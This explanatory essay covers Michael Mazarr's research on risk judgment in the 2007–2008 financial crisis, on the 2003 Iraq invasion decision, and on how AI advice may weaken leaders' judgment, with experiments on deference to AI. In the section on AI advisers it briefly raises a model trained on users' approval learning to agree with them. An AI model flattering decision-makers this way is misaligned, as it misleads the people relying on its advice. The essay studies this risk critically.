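# Michael Mazarr on AI and strategic judgment

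## What did Mazarr learn from the 2007–2008 financial crisis about risk and judgment?

Michael J. Mazarr is a political scientist at RAND, a US nonprofit research institute, who studies how governments make large decisions about war and security. Mazarr and Agachi (2025) argue in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* that AI could add a good deal to national power, but Mazarr also fears its effect on the people who use it. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) warns that people already hand tiring and uncertain thinking to AI models, and that leaders may become helpless observers if models come to make strategy at machine speed.

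Mazarr came to AI late. RAND's *How Societies Can Succeed in the AI Era* lists his earlier posts, including professor and associate dean at the National War College, where the US military educates senior officers and officials, and special assistant to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. In an interview that RAND (2026) published in June, Mazarr said he had started working on AI about two and a half years earlier. His research on the financial crisis predates that interview by roughly a decade and concerns bankers, risk officers and defense planners. He drew no lessons for AI in that research, so any it holds must be inferred.

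Strategic judgment means deciding what a state should aim for and risk when the facts are uncertain and values conflict. In *Fixes for Risk Assessment in Defense*, Mazarr (2015) gives examples of the "complex strategic judgments" that Washington faced at the time, such as whether to invade Syria and whether to conclude the nuclear deal with Iran.

A decision-support system is software that gathers information, forecasts or recommends options while a person makes the decision. Armed forces already use AI this way. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base that was assigned to build courses of action, the alternative plans a commander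 chooses from. The term also covers simpler tools, such as the military services' risk frameworks, which the Army War College's *Risk Management* calls "decision support systems".

Such systems carry two dangers, automation bias and false confidence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists it among the biases that commanders need to watch for in themselves. False confidence means being surer of a judgment than the evidence warrants, often because a procedure or a figure looks rigorous. It can arise without a machine, for example when a committee uses a color-coded chart, and the banks had a great deal of it before 2007.

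### The argument of *Rethinking Risk in National Security*

Mazarr (2016) argues in *Rethinking Risk in National Security* that elaborate procedures did not stop financial firms from taking excessive risks, and that the national security establishment may have been adopting risk management just as the crisis discredited it.

Banks were paying attention to risk before the crisis. Mazarr (2016), in *The True Character of Risk*, cites a 2006 Deloitte survey in which the vast majority of firms had a chief risk officer and a company-wide risk process, and most said they were very or extremely confident in their procedures. Many people had come to believe that regulators could rely on banks' own models when setting capital standards, the rules on how much capital a bank must hold against losses. This belief changed what firms did. They could cut reserves and borrow more because they trusted their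 risk process to reveal problems in time. A bank with $3 of its own money behind every $100 of assets loses all of it if those assets fall 3 percent in value, so confidence in the measurements left firms more exposed if the measurements were wrong.

The Pentagon introduced a framework for assessing risk in its 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, a periodic statement of strategy. Mazarr (2015) complains in *Rethinking Risk in Defense* that there were dozens of frameworks by 2015, and that officials used the word "risk" for different things: a threat, a gap between ends and means, a danger created by one's own strategy, or chance. The confusion has lasted, although Hoffman (2025), in *Risk*, credits the Joint Staff with a clear definition (the probability and consequence of an event causing harm to something valued) and a four-level scale. Hoffman also reports former Defense Secretary James Mattis's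 complaint that "low" and "moderate" risk mean little in the White House Situation Room because each community at the table defines risk differently.

### Value at risk

Mazarr singles out one of the banks' measures, value at risk, which is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small, stated probability over a stated period. If L is the loss over one day, the 99 percent value at risk is the smallest amount v for which P(L > v) ≤ 0.01.

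Suppose a hypothetical trading desk has a one-day 99 percent value at risk of $50 million. If the model is right, the desk should lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. The figure doesn't show how much more. One desk might lose $60 million on such days and another $2 billion, yet both would report $50 million. The figure also depends on the historical data used. If the bank calculates it from the last 500 trading days, the result depends mainly on the five or so worst days, so two calm years will produce a small number regardless of what risks are building up in the housing market.

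In Mazarr's own example, which has the same form, risk officers told their boards that there was a 5 percent chance of losing more than 25 percent of invested capital over the next year. A director can easily mistake the 25 percent for the maximum loss, but losses in the worst one-in-twenty years would be larger.

Mazarr was equally worried that senior decision-makers seldom heard about the critical assumptions behind risk estimates for securities that pooled subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit). A board that sees only the final percentage cannot tell which assumption produced it, and a single assumption can change it greatly. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five loans has a 5 percent chance of default. All five will default together about once in three million cases if the defaults are independent, but once in twenty if they all depend on the same fall in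 house prices.

In defense, a finding of "moderate risk" may similarly rest on guesses that could easily have gone the other way. Mazarr thinks such single verdicts let leaders close their minds when they should be debating the risk.

### Why leaders discounted the dangers

Mazarr argues that better calculations would have fixed only part of the problem. He contrasts a computational theory of risk, in which leaders mainly need accurate estimates, with a perceptual theory, in which failures come mostly from how leaders and organizations see the estimates they get. After the crisis, many firms bought more sophisticated models, which would be the right fix under the computational theory. Mazarr holds a strong form of the perceptual theory, claiming that human factors "will defeat procedures every time."

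Mazarr's main example is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its Risk Assessment and Control unit had more than 150 analysts and a $30 million budget, and any significant deal needed its formal approval. Outsiders admired the unit, but after the collapse, executives admitted that the company had routinely ignored its analyses. The unit's head reportedly hesitated to confront senior leaders who wanted a deal, and the chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, had boasted of choosing someone so compliant. Many banks, by contrast, trusted their numbers too much. Better estimates might have helped them somewhat, but would not have helped Enron, because its leaders largely ignored the estimates they had.

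Skewed incentives affect the people who measure risk as well as the people who take it. Aggressive firms honored whoever argued for a venture that promised revenue, and risk analysts felt pressure, sometimes unspoken, to shade their estimates toward what the organization already wanted. Mazarr stresses the cognitive biases of wishful thinking and overconfidence, both common among senior leaders in action-oriented firms. Personality made these biases worse, because finance before 2007 was full of self-styled gunslingers, and a trader with a brilliant record could become someone nobody in the firm dared to question.

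Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to suppress its members' doubts for the sake of agreement. Culture lasts longer and has wider effects, since it consists of what an organization rewards and punishes year after year. When a firm's leaders plainly value gain over caution, staff learn to keep warnings to themselves, and a formal risk process does little to change that.

Indifference to consequences is the least familiar item on Mazarr's list and perhaps the most important. Bankers who feel that their firm has to act do not weigh the possible outcomes at all, unlike overconfident bankers, who misjudge them. Mazarr writes that many firms bought into mortgage-backed securities in this state, feeling such an urgent need to keep up with the industry that they did not believe they had a choice. People in this state may still talk about risk, but it never changes their decision. Mazarr sees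 the same refusal to take consequences seriously behind the chaos in Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

This is why he cares more about gray swans than black ones. A black swan, a term the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb made famous, is a shock that nobody could have predicted. Gray swans are dangers that people discuss and even warn of, but then discount. Michele Wucker described a similar idea, which she calls gray rhinos, in a 2016 book, and GARP's *Swans Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates* quotes her remark that she has lost count of the crises that people called black swans despite plentiful warnings. If most disasters are gray swans, better detection helps less than one would hope, because somebody had usually detected the danger already.

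Mazarr's evidence comes from cases of failure, which limits what it can prove. He writes that just about every firm that crashed in 2007–2008 had an untouchable trader or executive, but we would also need to know how many of the surviving firms had one. He is not entirely consistent about the models either. In 2015 he described the whole quantitative edifice as resting partly on sand, but a year later he wrote that the fundamental problem was not in processes or models. The two statements can be reconciled if bad models did most of their damage because incentives and overconfidence kept anyone from questioning them, which is probably the best reading.

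### Risk and uncertainty

An insurer deals with risk, because it can estimate probabilities with some precision from large sets of comparable cases. Some personnel and program questions in defense are similar, and Mazarr does not object to data-driven analysis of them. A decision to go to war involves uncertainty, where nobody has a reliable basis for estimating the probabilities.

Mazarr argues that the future can't be extracted from present information, because dozens of variables interact and people make choices that nobody can foresee. He wrote in 2015 that no algorithm could accurately forecast Pakistan's condition ten years out, however much data it had. He was not writing about today's AI, but his claim is about the limits of the information rather than the software, so a more capable model does not obviously answer it. Each case is also nearly unique, so an American threat that has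 deterred someone three times in a row may not deter them a fourth time. And values often decide the matter before the data can. In his example, the decision whether to send units to Iraq to fight the Islamic State had as much to do with honoring a commitment and past sacrifice as with any measurable security benefit.

### Outcome assessment and the other remedies

In *Principles of Effective Risk Management*, a chapter of the book, Mazarr (2016) draws two lessons from the crisis: the concept of risk had fragmented and become incoherent, and common errors of thinking push leaders toward urgent choices without considering the consequences. He traces his central proposal, outcome assessment, to these lessons. Outcome assessment is a disciplined examination, before the decision, of "things that could go wrong through the implementation of alternative strategies." It covers what one's own plan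 might bring about, whereas a threat assessment covers what an adversary might do.

Mazarr would have a presidential directive require such an assessment for every major national security decision. To be complete, it would have to cover the effects on US military institutions, the reactions of other actors, possible second-order effects and the implications of failure. Its purpose is to make senior leaders argue over questions like how likely their assumptions are to be wrong and whether several risks connect in ways they had missed, rather than to produce a grade. They might still choose a risky option, but they would know it was risky.

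Mazarr also wants a culture in which leaders value people who bring warnings, hold even favored colleagues accountable for the risks they run, and keep risky positions visible. Because foresight will fail anyway, he wants forces and institutions that can absorb surprise. This requires a wide range of military capabilities, arranged so that losing one does not disable the others, and buffers like those that capital requirements give banks.

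If human factors defeat procedures every time, they will defeat a mandatory outcome assessment too. Enron also had mandatory approval. Whether the assessment works would then depend entirely on the surrounding culture. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, agreed with Mazarr's 2015 articles but called the Pentagon's culture in many ways the polar opposite of the one he describes, because its budget process and its emphasis on cooperation among the services favor consensus and give dissent little chance.

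Hoffman, who builds on Mazarr's work, trusts procedure more than Mazarr does. For every major strategy decision, he would require a risk matrix, which plots each danger by likelihood and severity; a red team, which is assigned to challenge the plan; and a premortem, in which planners imagine that the plan has failed and explain why. His model is the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. The National Security Council began with seven options, the CIA had a red team review the intelligence, and each senior adviser had to state a preference. But a single success chosen after the fact is weak evidence that these procedures work. President Obama had also asked for the range of options and the red-team review himself, so the case looks more like an example of the culture Mazarr favors than of a procedure overcoming a reluctant leader.

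### The case for formal methods

In *War and Chance*, Friedman makes the best case for assessing probabilities in foreign policy despite all this. He argues that officials often avoid the task and make worse decisions as a result. Drawing on evidence that includes a database of nearly one million geopolitical forecasts and experiments with hundreds of national security professionals, he argues that subjective estimates can be coherent, meaningful and useful. A president who orders a strike has in effect judged its chance of success to be high enough, and leaving that chance unstated only protects the judgment from challenge. Mazarr's own complaint about "moderate risk" arguably supports Friedman, since colleagues can dispute an estimate of 30 percent, and later check it against events, far more easily than an adjective.

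CSIS's *Rethinking Risk in Great Power Competition* proposes using Bayesian reasoning in defense planning, which means starting with an estimate and revising it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. If an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 10 percent, then sees a troop movement that is three times as likely before an attack as at other times, the rule raises the estimate to 25 percent. Mazarr's point about unique cases applies to the "three times" figure, because in a new kind of crisis there may be no record from which to get it.

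In his book, Mazarr accepts the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that groups can raise their forecasting success rate by using careful methods and constant updating. But he notes Tetlock's own admission that accuracy falls as questions grow more uncertain and nonlinear, and he thinks most of the biggest decisions senior officials face are of that sort.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Forecasts in a database can be scored only on questions that events later settle, and events never settle "should we invade?" But that decision involves many questions that events do settle, such as whether a neighbor will close its border or whether the defeated army will disband, and formal methods can improve the answers to those. Formal methods cannot determine how much weight a leader should give an ally's trust or the lives of soldiers. Mazarr criticizes the financial firms for using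 models suited to narrow questions to justify very large bets, without exercising careful judgment.

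## Why did the United States invade Iraq, in Mazarr's account?

Mazarr's second study of failure, *Leap of Faith* (2019), examines a single decision, the US invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Mazarr argues that within about three months of the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush's administration had committed itself to removing Saddam Hussein, Iraq's dictator. Bush and his advisers never met to debate whether an invasion was a good idea. They felt that removing Saddam was right and urgent, so they gave little serious thought to what would come after.

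Mazarr's *Leap of Faith* draws on nine years of research, over 100 interviews with participants, and hundreds of declassified US and British documents, according to its publisher's page (Hachette, 2019). Forney (2022), reviewing the book in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, judges that no other work on the early decision draws more deeply on personal recollections. But the interviewees were looking back on a war that had gone badly, and because they spoke anonymously, readers can't tell which of them had reasons to blame a rival.

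### Old beliefs and a sudden opening

Mazarr begins with what he calls evolved collective beliefs, certainties that officials come to share over years and stop examining. One was that Saddam would do anything to get a nuclear arsenal. Many officials concluded this after the 1991 Gulf War, when US intelligence found that he had been much closer to having one than anyone had thought. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which provided $97 million in military assistance for opposition groups, and the next month President Clinton committed the United States to regime change. The other belief was that Americans, as the good guys, have a right and even an obligation to reshape the world. Mazarr describes this self-image as "messianic" in *Why Did America Invade Iraq*, a podcast interview with Trevor Burrus. He thinks it grew much stronger once the Cold War ended and no other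 power could check the United States.

These beliefs alone did not produce an invasion. In the summer of 2001, the deputies of Bush's top national security officials drew up "A Liberation Strategy" for Iraq, which called for more support for the opposition, tighter sanctions and more intrusive inspections. It included no direct US military action and had little effect.

To explain what changed, Mazarr (2007), in *The Iraq War and Agenda Setting*, uses political scientist John Kingdon's model, in which advocates develop a favored policy years in advance and then wait for a problem to attach it to. A crisis opens a brief "policy window" in which officials have no time to design a new policy, so they adopt an existing proposal. A circle of mostly Republican activists had been promoting Saddam's overthrow since the 1990s. Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, later Bush's defense secretary and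 deputy defense secretary, both signed a 1998 letter to Clinton urging it. When the September 11 attacks came, nobody had a global counterterrorism strategy ready, but these men had a case against Saddam. This would explain, without a conspiracy, why they kept linking Iraq to an attack in which it had little or no part.

Mazarr thinks people overlook an earlier choice that made Iraq a likely target. Within two or three days of the attacks, Bush's officials had agreed to wage a global war on terrorism and on regimes friendly to it. They could have gone after only the perpetrators in Afghanistan, which Mazarr considers a perfectly reasonable strategy. Once they chose a global war, they needed further targets. Saddam was the most hated candidate, and his army looked easy to beat.

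### A decision without a meeting

At Camp David on September 15, 2001, the Defense Department proposed three initial targets: al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Iraq. Bush put Iraq off. State Department officials left believing they had defeated the idea of attacking Iraq, while Defense Department officials believed only the timing was undecided. On November 21 Bush told Rumsfeld to update the war plans for Iraq, and on December 28 General Tommy Franks, who headed US Central Command, briefed Bush on the plans at his Texas ranch. In April 2002 Bush told a British television interviewer that he had made up his mind that Saddam needed to go.

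Many officials outside the inner circle still thought the question was open. In early July 2002, Richard Haass, the State Department's head of policy planning, asked the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, whether they were sure about putting Iraq first. She told him not to waste his breath because the decision was already final.

Mazarr found no meeting at which anyone laid out the options, costs and risks of invading and asked for a choice. Rice said in 2002 that there had been no decision meeting. Bush admitted to the journalist Bob Woodward that he never asked Colin Powell, his secretary of state, whether attacking Iraq was the right thing to do, and Rumsfeld could not recall a formal moment when Bush had asked him. The closest thing to a debate was an August 2002 meeting that Powell requested to make sure Bush had thought through the problems. In Mazarr's telling, Powell asked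 whether Bush was aware of the risks, Bush said yes, and Powell let the matter rest.

A proper meeting might not have stopped the war, since people close to Powell told Mazarr that he never really objected to removing Saddam. But it would at least have forced someone to present a plan for governing Iraq, and hardly any plan existed.

The exact date of the commitment is less certain than the fact that no meeting was held to decide on it. Mazarr gives great weight to some British documents from early December 2001. Freedman, who served on Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, replies in *Forgetting Allies* (2019) that some of these had little discernible effect, and that Mazarr misread another as a plan for tricking Western publics into war. It was a note from Prime Minister Tony Blair to Bush, meant to dissuade him from rushing into action. Freedman leaves the analysis of American decisions to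 others, and the American evidence for an early commitment does not depend on the British documents.

### Planning for the occupation

Oregon Catalyst's *The Leap of Faith in Iraq* (2024) reprints a passage in which Mazarr explains how conviction kept leaders from weighing consequences. He draws on the idea of sacred values, which are commitments people refuse to trade off against any downsides. A leader who holds one feels driven to act regardless of consequences but keeps thinking about them. To escape the discomfort, the leader adopts a scheme that seems to take care of the consequences. In Iraq, the scheme was for the United States to stay out of the aftermath. One source summed it up as staying for about a month, handing over to the Iraqis and coming home.

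Mazarr saw indifference to consequences in bankers before 2007. Bush's officials did think about the aftermath of the invasion, but in a way that protected the decision to invade. A senior official suspected that the war's advocates had convinced themselves that the United States would stay only briefly, because an honest estimate of the costs would have undermined their case.

Vice President Dick Cheney's record suggests that overconfidence alone does not explain the one-month plan. In a television documentary about the first Gulf War, he had explained at length why American troops had not gone on to Baghdad. He said it would have been very expensive, the world would have turned against the United States, and its forces would have become stuck. Cheney knew the risks, yet Mazarr finds that as vice president he did very little, if anything, to reduce them.

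Others knew them too. NATO had at first used some 60,000 troops to keep order in the Balkans in the 1990s, and about 12,000 were still there in 2002. Studies of Iraqi society described deep corruption and found no technocratic elite left to run the country. In July 2002 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service told Blair's ministers that Washington had hardly discussed the aftermath. Members of Franks's command tried to plan for the period after the fighting. Mazarr says that everybody who looked into the question expected a disaster.

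The warnings had little effect, partly because of the policy's origins. For years the activists had imagined Iraqi rebels overthrowing Saddam with some American help and then governing the country themselves, so they had never needed a detailed plan for running it. The assumption that Iraqis would govern remained when the policy became an American invasion. Afghanistan seemed to confirm it, because in 2002 Washington appeared to have installed a government there and left only small forces behind.

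Nobody in authority took responsibility for the problem either. Franks resisted his staff's postwar planning, saying civilians would handle it, although no one thought the State Department could. Mazarr thinks Rumsfeld actively did not want a plan, because he hoped to leave quickly. Mazarr calls the evidence overwhelming but admits that no document proves it. Wolfowitz and Douglas Feith, the undersecretary of defense, still say they had a plan, an Interim Iraqi Authority, but Mazarr does not consider it a real one. He also thinks Rice should have told the president that no one knew what to do with the country and advised him to wait. Several interviewees told him that Bush's only formal briefing on postwar Iraq was a one-hour presentation.

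The disagreement came into the open only after the invasion. US forces had begun to withdraw within weeks. Then, in May 2003, Paul Bremer arrived to head the occupation authority, convinced that the Americans would have to stay for a while. This shocked Rumsfeld. Other American officials were still due to fly in for talks on a new Iraqi government, which were meant to allow US forces to leave.

### Failures of information and of judgment

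The public case for war was that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. He had in fact dismantled his programs in the mid-1990s, though he kept many of the experts employed and meant to revive the work eventually. He also assumed that the Americans knew this and were bluffing. Mazarr holds that senior U.S. officials sincerely believed the weapons existed, after years of intelligence that seemed solid. To that extent, the failure was due to bad information, and better intelligence could have corrected it.

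The invasion was also partly a failure of judgment. When Bush saw the full case on the weapons, he was surprised at how thin it was. George Tenet, the CIA director, assured him that it was a "slam dunk", when Tenet should have sent his analysts back to check. Analysts on the Joint Staff had pointed out how little anyone knew for certain. The intelligence agencies correctly and explicitly rejected the claim that Saddam had ties to terrorists, but officials in the Pentagon and the vice president's office kept making it.

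The occupation was almost entirely a failure of judgment. Mazarr does not sort the errors under these two headings himself, but he says that motivated reasoning, in which people accept whatever supports a conclusion they already want, affected thinking about the aftermath even more than thinking about the weapons. Better analysts would have given Bush's officials another warning like those they were already discounting. Accurate intelligence on the weapons would have deprived Bush of his main public argument, and he might have lost the support of Congress or Blair. It is harder to say whether he would have changed his own mind, since Mazarr reports that Wolfowitz, Feith and others have spoken as if the decision did not really depend on the weapons.

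Still, the two kinds of failure aren't fully separate. A general expectation of disaster is easy to dismiss, but an estimate that Iraq would need a given number of troops for a given number of years would have been harder to ignore. This is Friedman's argument for stating probabilities openly.

### Fear or a show of power

The historian Melvyn Leffler disputes both the motive and the timing in his book *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023). Costigliola, Casler and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 15-6*, describe Leffler's explanation as centered on Bush and his advisers' fear that Saddam might pass weapons to terrorists. Leffler gives missionary feeling little part in the decision. He says Bush wanted a more democratic Iraq but did not go to war for that reason.

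Leffler also accepts Bush's "coercive diplomacy" as a sincere attempt, from September 2002, to make Saddam disarm by threatening force and demanding new inspections. He says Bush decided on war only in January 2003, after Iraq had failed to comply fully. Leffler's evidence includes Bush's agreement with Blair in the summer of 2002 that war would be unnecessary if Saddam disclosed and gave up his weapons.

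Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, sides with Mazarr on this. The administration doubted that inspections could work and set such a demanding standard for success that they were nearly certain to fail. Megan Stewart, one of the roundtable's reviewers, adds that Bush refused to give the inspectors more time when they seemed to be making progress. As a compromise, Stieb suggests that Bush's deep pessimism about Saddam amounted in practice to a decision for war, even if it was not entirely final. That fits the evidence better than the view that Bush made a firm decision in 2001 or the view that he kept an open mind until 2003.

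Leffler's critics say he trusts his interviews with former officials too much. Mazarr also relies on such interviews, and his are anonymous. Another reviewer, James Lebovic, asks why careful, frightened officials never met with the president to make the critical decisions, and why they paid so little attention to the consequences. Mazarr answers both questions better than Leffler does. But he needs the fear Leffler describes to explain the timing, because the beliefs in his own account were years old by 2001. Fear and moral conviction could also have worked together, since either can make delay feel intolerable.

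Butt (2019), in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, argues that the invasion was a "performative war". The September 11 attacks had damaged America's standing as the dominant power, and its leaders wanted to frighten potential challengers by crushing a defiant enemy. In his view, Afghanistan was too small a victory, and nothing Saddam offered could have prevented the war, because only fighting would demonstrate strength. Butt doubts that officials were sincere about Iraq's weapons, because most of the evidence for their sincerity consists of public statements made while they were trying to win support for the war.

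Rovner (2019), in *Article Review Forum 110*, introduces two reviews of Butt's article. In one, Richard Hanania finds no "smoking gun" for the thesis but notes that it would explain the missing postwar plans, since leaders who wanted a quick display of force would care much less about what followed. Hanania also doubts that Cheney or Rumsfeld ever believed democracy would spring up by itself. This complicates Mazarr's account, because he blames those two men most but attributes the hope of bringing Iraqis a better future to Bush. Mazarr's thesis seems to fit Bush, but Butt's seems to be a better explanation of Cheney and Rumsfeld.

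Mazarr's account is compatible with both fear and a wish to display power as motives for the war. Because officials never debated the war, they didn't have to find out that they wanted different things from it. Bush could look forward to a democratic Iraq and Rumsfeld to a quick exit until Bremer's arrival made them choose. The lack of debate explains this confusion better than either motive does.

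Mazarr leaves open how much depended on the particular people in office. Butt believes that Al Gore would have felt the same pressure for war if he had won the 2000 election. Hanania objects that about 97 percent of Republicans in Congress voted to authorize force in October 2002, compared with 43 percent of Democrats. In his 2007 article, Mazarr thought an invasion would probably have seemed less attractive to a Gore administration, or even to one led by Bush's father. The book spreads the blame much more widely, across both parties, the press and a policy process that favored consensus. Mazarr also has no full explanation for Cheney's shift from caution about Baghdad to certainty, which he calls one of the most puzzling aspects of the decision.

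## Does AI advice improve or weaken leaders' judgment?

In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr concedes that leaders may be too arrogant, and too unsure of the results, ever to hand strategy over to AI completely. They might take guidance and ideas from it but still make most choices themselves. Even then, they could fall into what Mazarr calls "cognitive surrender", the habit of outsourcing hard thinking to AI models, on decisions as hard as whether to go to war.

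In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer in place of one's own judgment, without examining it. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a mental task to a tool, such as a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. For example, a president is offloading when he asks an AI system how many troops past occupations needed, but surrendering if he asks whether to invade and adopts the answer without examining it.

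In the June 2026 interview with RAND, Mazarr used "cognitive offloading" more loosely. He applied it to people who rely on AI to do their thinking, which Shaw and Nave would call surrender, and to people who lose their ambition because they expect AI to take their jobs. He thinks the result depends on choices that Americans have hardly begun to discuss. AI could increase citizens' agency, for example by helping someone make a legal case against a local government office, or it could end up "stealing their agency" and passing it to something abstract.

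Mazarr was talking about society at large, not war cabinets. A president already has experts to do much of his thinking, so an AI adviser would compete with them rather than provide missing help.

### How US commands use AI advice

US headquarters already get AI advice, mostly about how to fight rather than whether to fight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command relied on Claude to identify and rank about 1,000 targets on the opening day of the 2026 campaign against Iran. In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds. People still select the targets. Richards and Arrington report that in August the Pentagon made ChatGPT Mil available across its workforce for planning and logistics documents.

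The Pentagon's January strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry worry that this leaves too little time to find out where a new model fails. They also expect articulate recommendations with precise coordinates to encourage automation bias.

### Three old failures with an AI adviser

Mazarr's warning about surrender is his own. The comparisons that follow, with the banks and with Iraq, are inferences from his earlier books.

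Before 2007, bank directors trusted single figures without seeing the assumptions behind them. An AI adviser could help reduce this false precision by letting a director or a president ask which assumption mattered most, change it and get a new estimate in minutes. But it could also supply precise figures for questions nobody can quantify, and people could misread even its well-founded figures.

Richards and Arrington report that in a test at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system built its courses of action in under a minute, with a viability rating of 97 percent. Human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 percent. "Viable" meant roughly that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces, but a general who heard only "97 percent" could easily mistake it for the chance of winning. The vendor had also cleaned up the data beforehand, and one operator called the output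 an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

Leaders also fail because their staff tell them what they want to hear. Enron's analysts, for example, had reason to fear the executives whose deals they judged. An AI adviser has no career to protect, so it might deliver a warning that the analysts would have softened. But the people who choose the model, its data and its instructions still have careers to protect. A model trained on its users' approval may also learn to agree with them.

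Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, add that an agency could gain influence by building an AI system, and that the best-funded agencies will probably build the best systems. The officials who kept tying Saddam to terrorists could have used their own AI system to produce a polished case for the claim whenever they needed one. A leader who dislikes an AI's answer can also rephrase the question until the AI gives a more welcome answer, without the risk that an adviser will resign in protest.

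AI advice would probably help least when leaders are already convinced, because conviction affects which questions they ask. Suppose Bush's officials had had a capable AI adviser in 2002 and had asked it how to win quickly in Iraq. It could have given sound advice on force size, routes and timing. The invasion did succeed quickly, so the advice would have been right on that narrow question, and it would have made the officials more confident about the whole venture.

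If they had asked what would follow victory, the adviser could have pointed to the 12,000 NATO troops still in the Balkans, the lack of any agency ready to govern Iraq, and the question of who would pay the police. People in the government already knew much of this, but the adviser would have let Bush hear it directly, without depending on Rice or Franks to raise it.

But a leader who is certain that a war is right has little reason to ask about the aftermath. He might even tell the AI adviser to assume a handover to Iraqis within a month, and get a coherent plan built on that assumption. Mazarr's proposed outcome assessment would at least require someone to ask about the aftermath every time, whether a person or an AI supplied the answer.

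### Experiments on deference to AI

Shaw and Nave tested how readily people adopt an AI's answers. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants tried seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

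The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. They consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles, and when its answer was wrong, they followed it about 80 percent of the time.

| Condition | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Chatbot available, set to be right | 71.0% | 77.0% (both chatbot conditions together) |
| Chatbot available, set to be wrong | 31.5% | 77.0% (both chatbot conditions together) |

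Across the two chatbot conditions, people were correct about 51 percent of the time, about 5 points better than people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's advice was wrong. Following a usually reliable source can be sensible, and participants had no way of knowing that this one was rigged. But their confidence rose by almost 12 points, more than the gain in accuracy justified, and it did not reliably fall as the number of wrong answers increased.

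Overconfidence is especially dangerous in a crisis. Alnajar, reviewing the volume that contains Mazarr's chapter, quotes Jacquelyn Schneider's conclusion from experiments and war games that fear is "far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence". Preemption means striking first because one expects an attack.

Because the study measures surrender by the answers people gave, it cannot distinguish someone who checked the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing from someone who never checked.

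The later experiments are more relevant to leaders. In one, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made them less accurate, but they followed wrong advice about as often as people without a limit, 72 percent of the time compared with 75 percent. In the other, with 450 people, the researchers paid some participants for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 percent in the control group.

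Because the money and the feedback came together, nobody can tell which of them helped. This matters for presidents, who have far larger stakes than any participant but seldom learn promptly whether a judgment was right. If the improvement came from feedback, that remedy isn't available for the decisions that matter most. Nave says in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that a good AI system should help people when it is right and not harm them when it is wrong. It is possible to check whether a system meets that standard on a puzzle, but finding out after an invasion may take years, and even then people will dispute the result.

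Military training may make people more careful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all university-educated and aged 25 or under. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. The survey described each adviser as an AI system or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested.

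The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the trials counted, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These figures include many trials in which the advice was correct and so could not cause this error. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, the estimates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The young civilians showed no clear sensitivity to testing.

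Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is the better guide. Their example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system. In the experiment, aversion appeared common in both groups, at 44.4 percent for the cadets and 45.1 percent for the public.

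Those figures probably overstate aversion to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer. Yet the 516 cadet trials they report nearly equal the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which is about 519 (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in 44 percent of them). If the count includes trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, a cadet who sensibly kept a correct answer would count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

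The finding on automation bias looks stronger, but it comes from a shape-matching task done by people in their early twenties. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The cadets answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the experiment did not test whether training explains the difference between the two groups. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with mid-career and late-career officers.

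They also measured only errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, and not errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no warning. Errors of omission are closer to what went wrong over Iraq. If an adviser answers a question about winning but never mentions the aftermath, leaders have no bad advice to reject.

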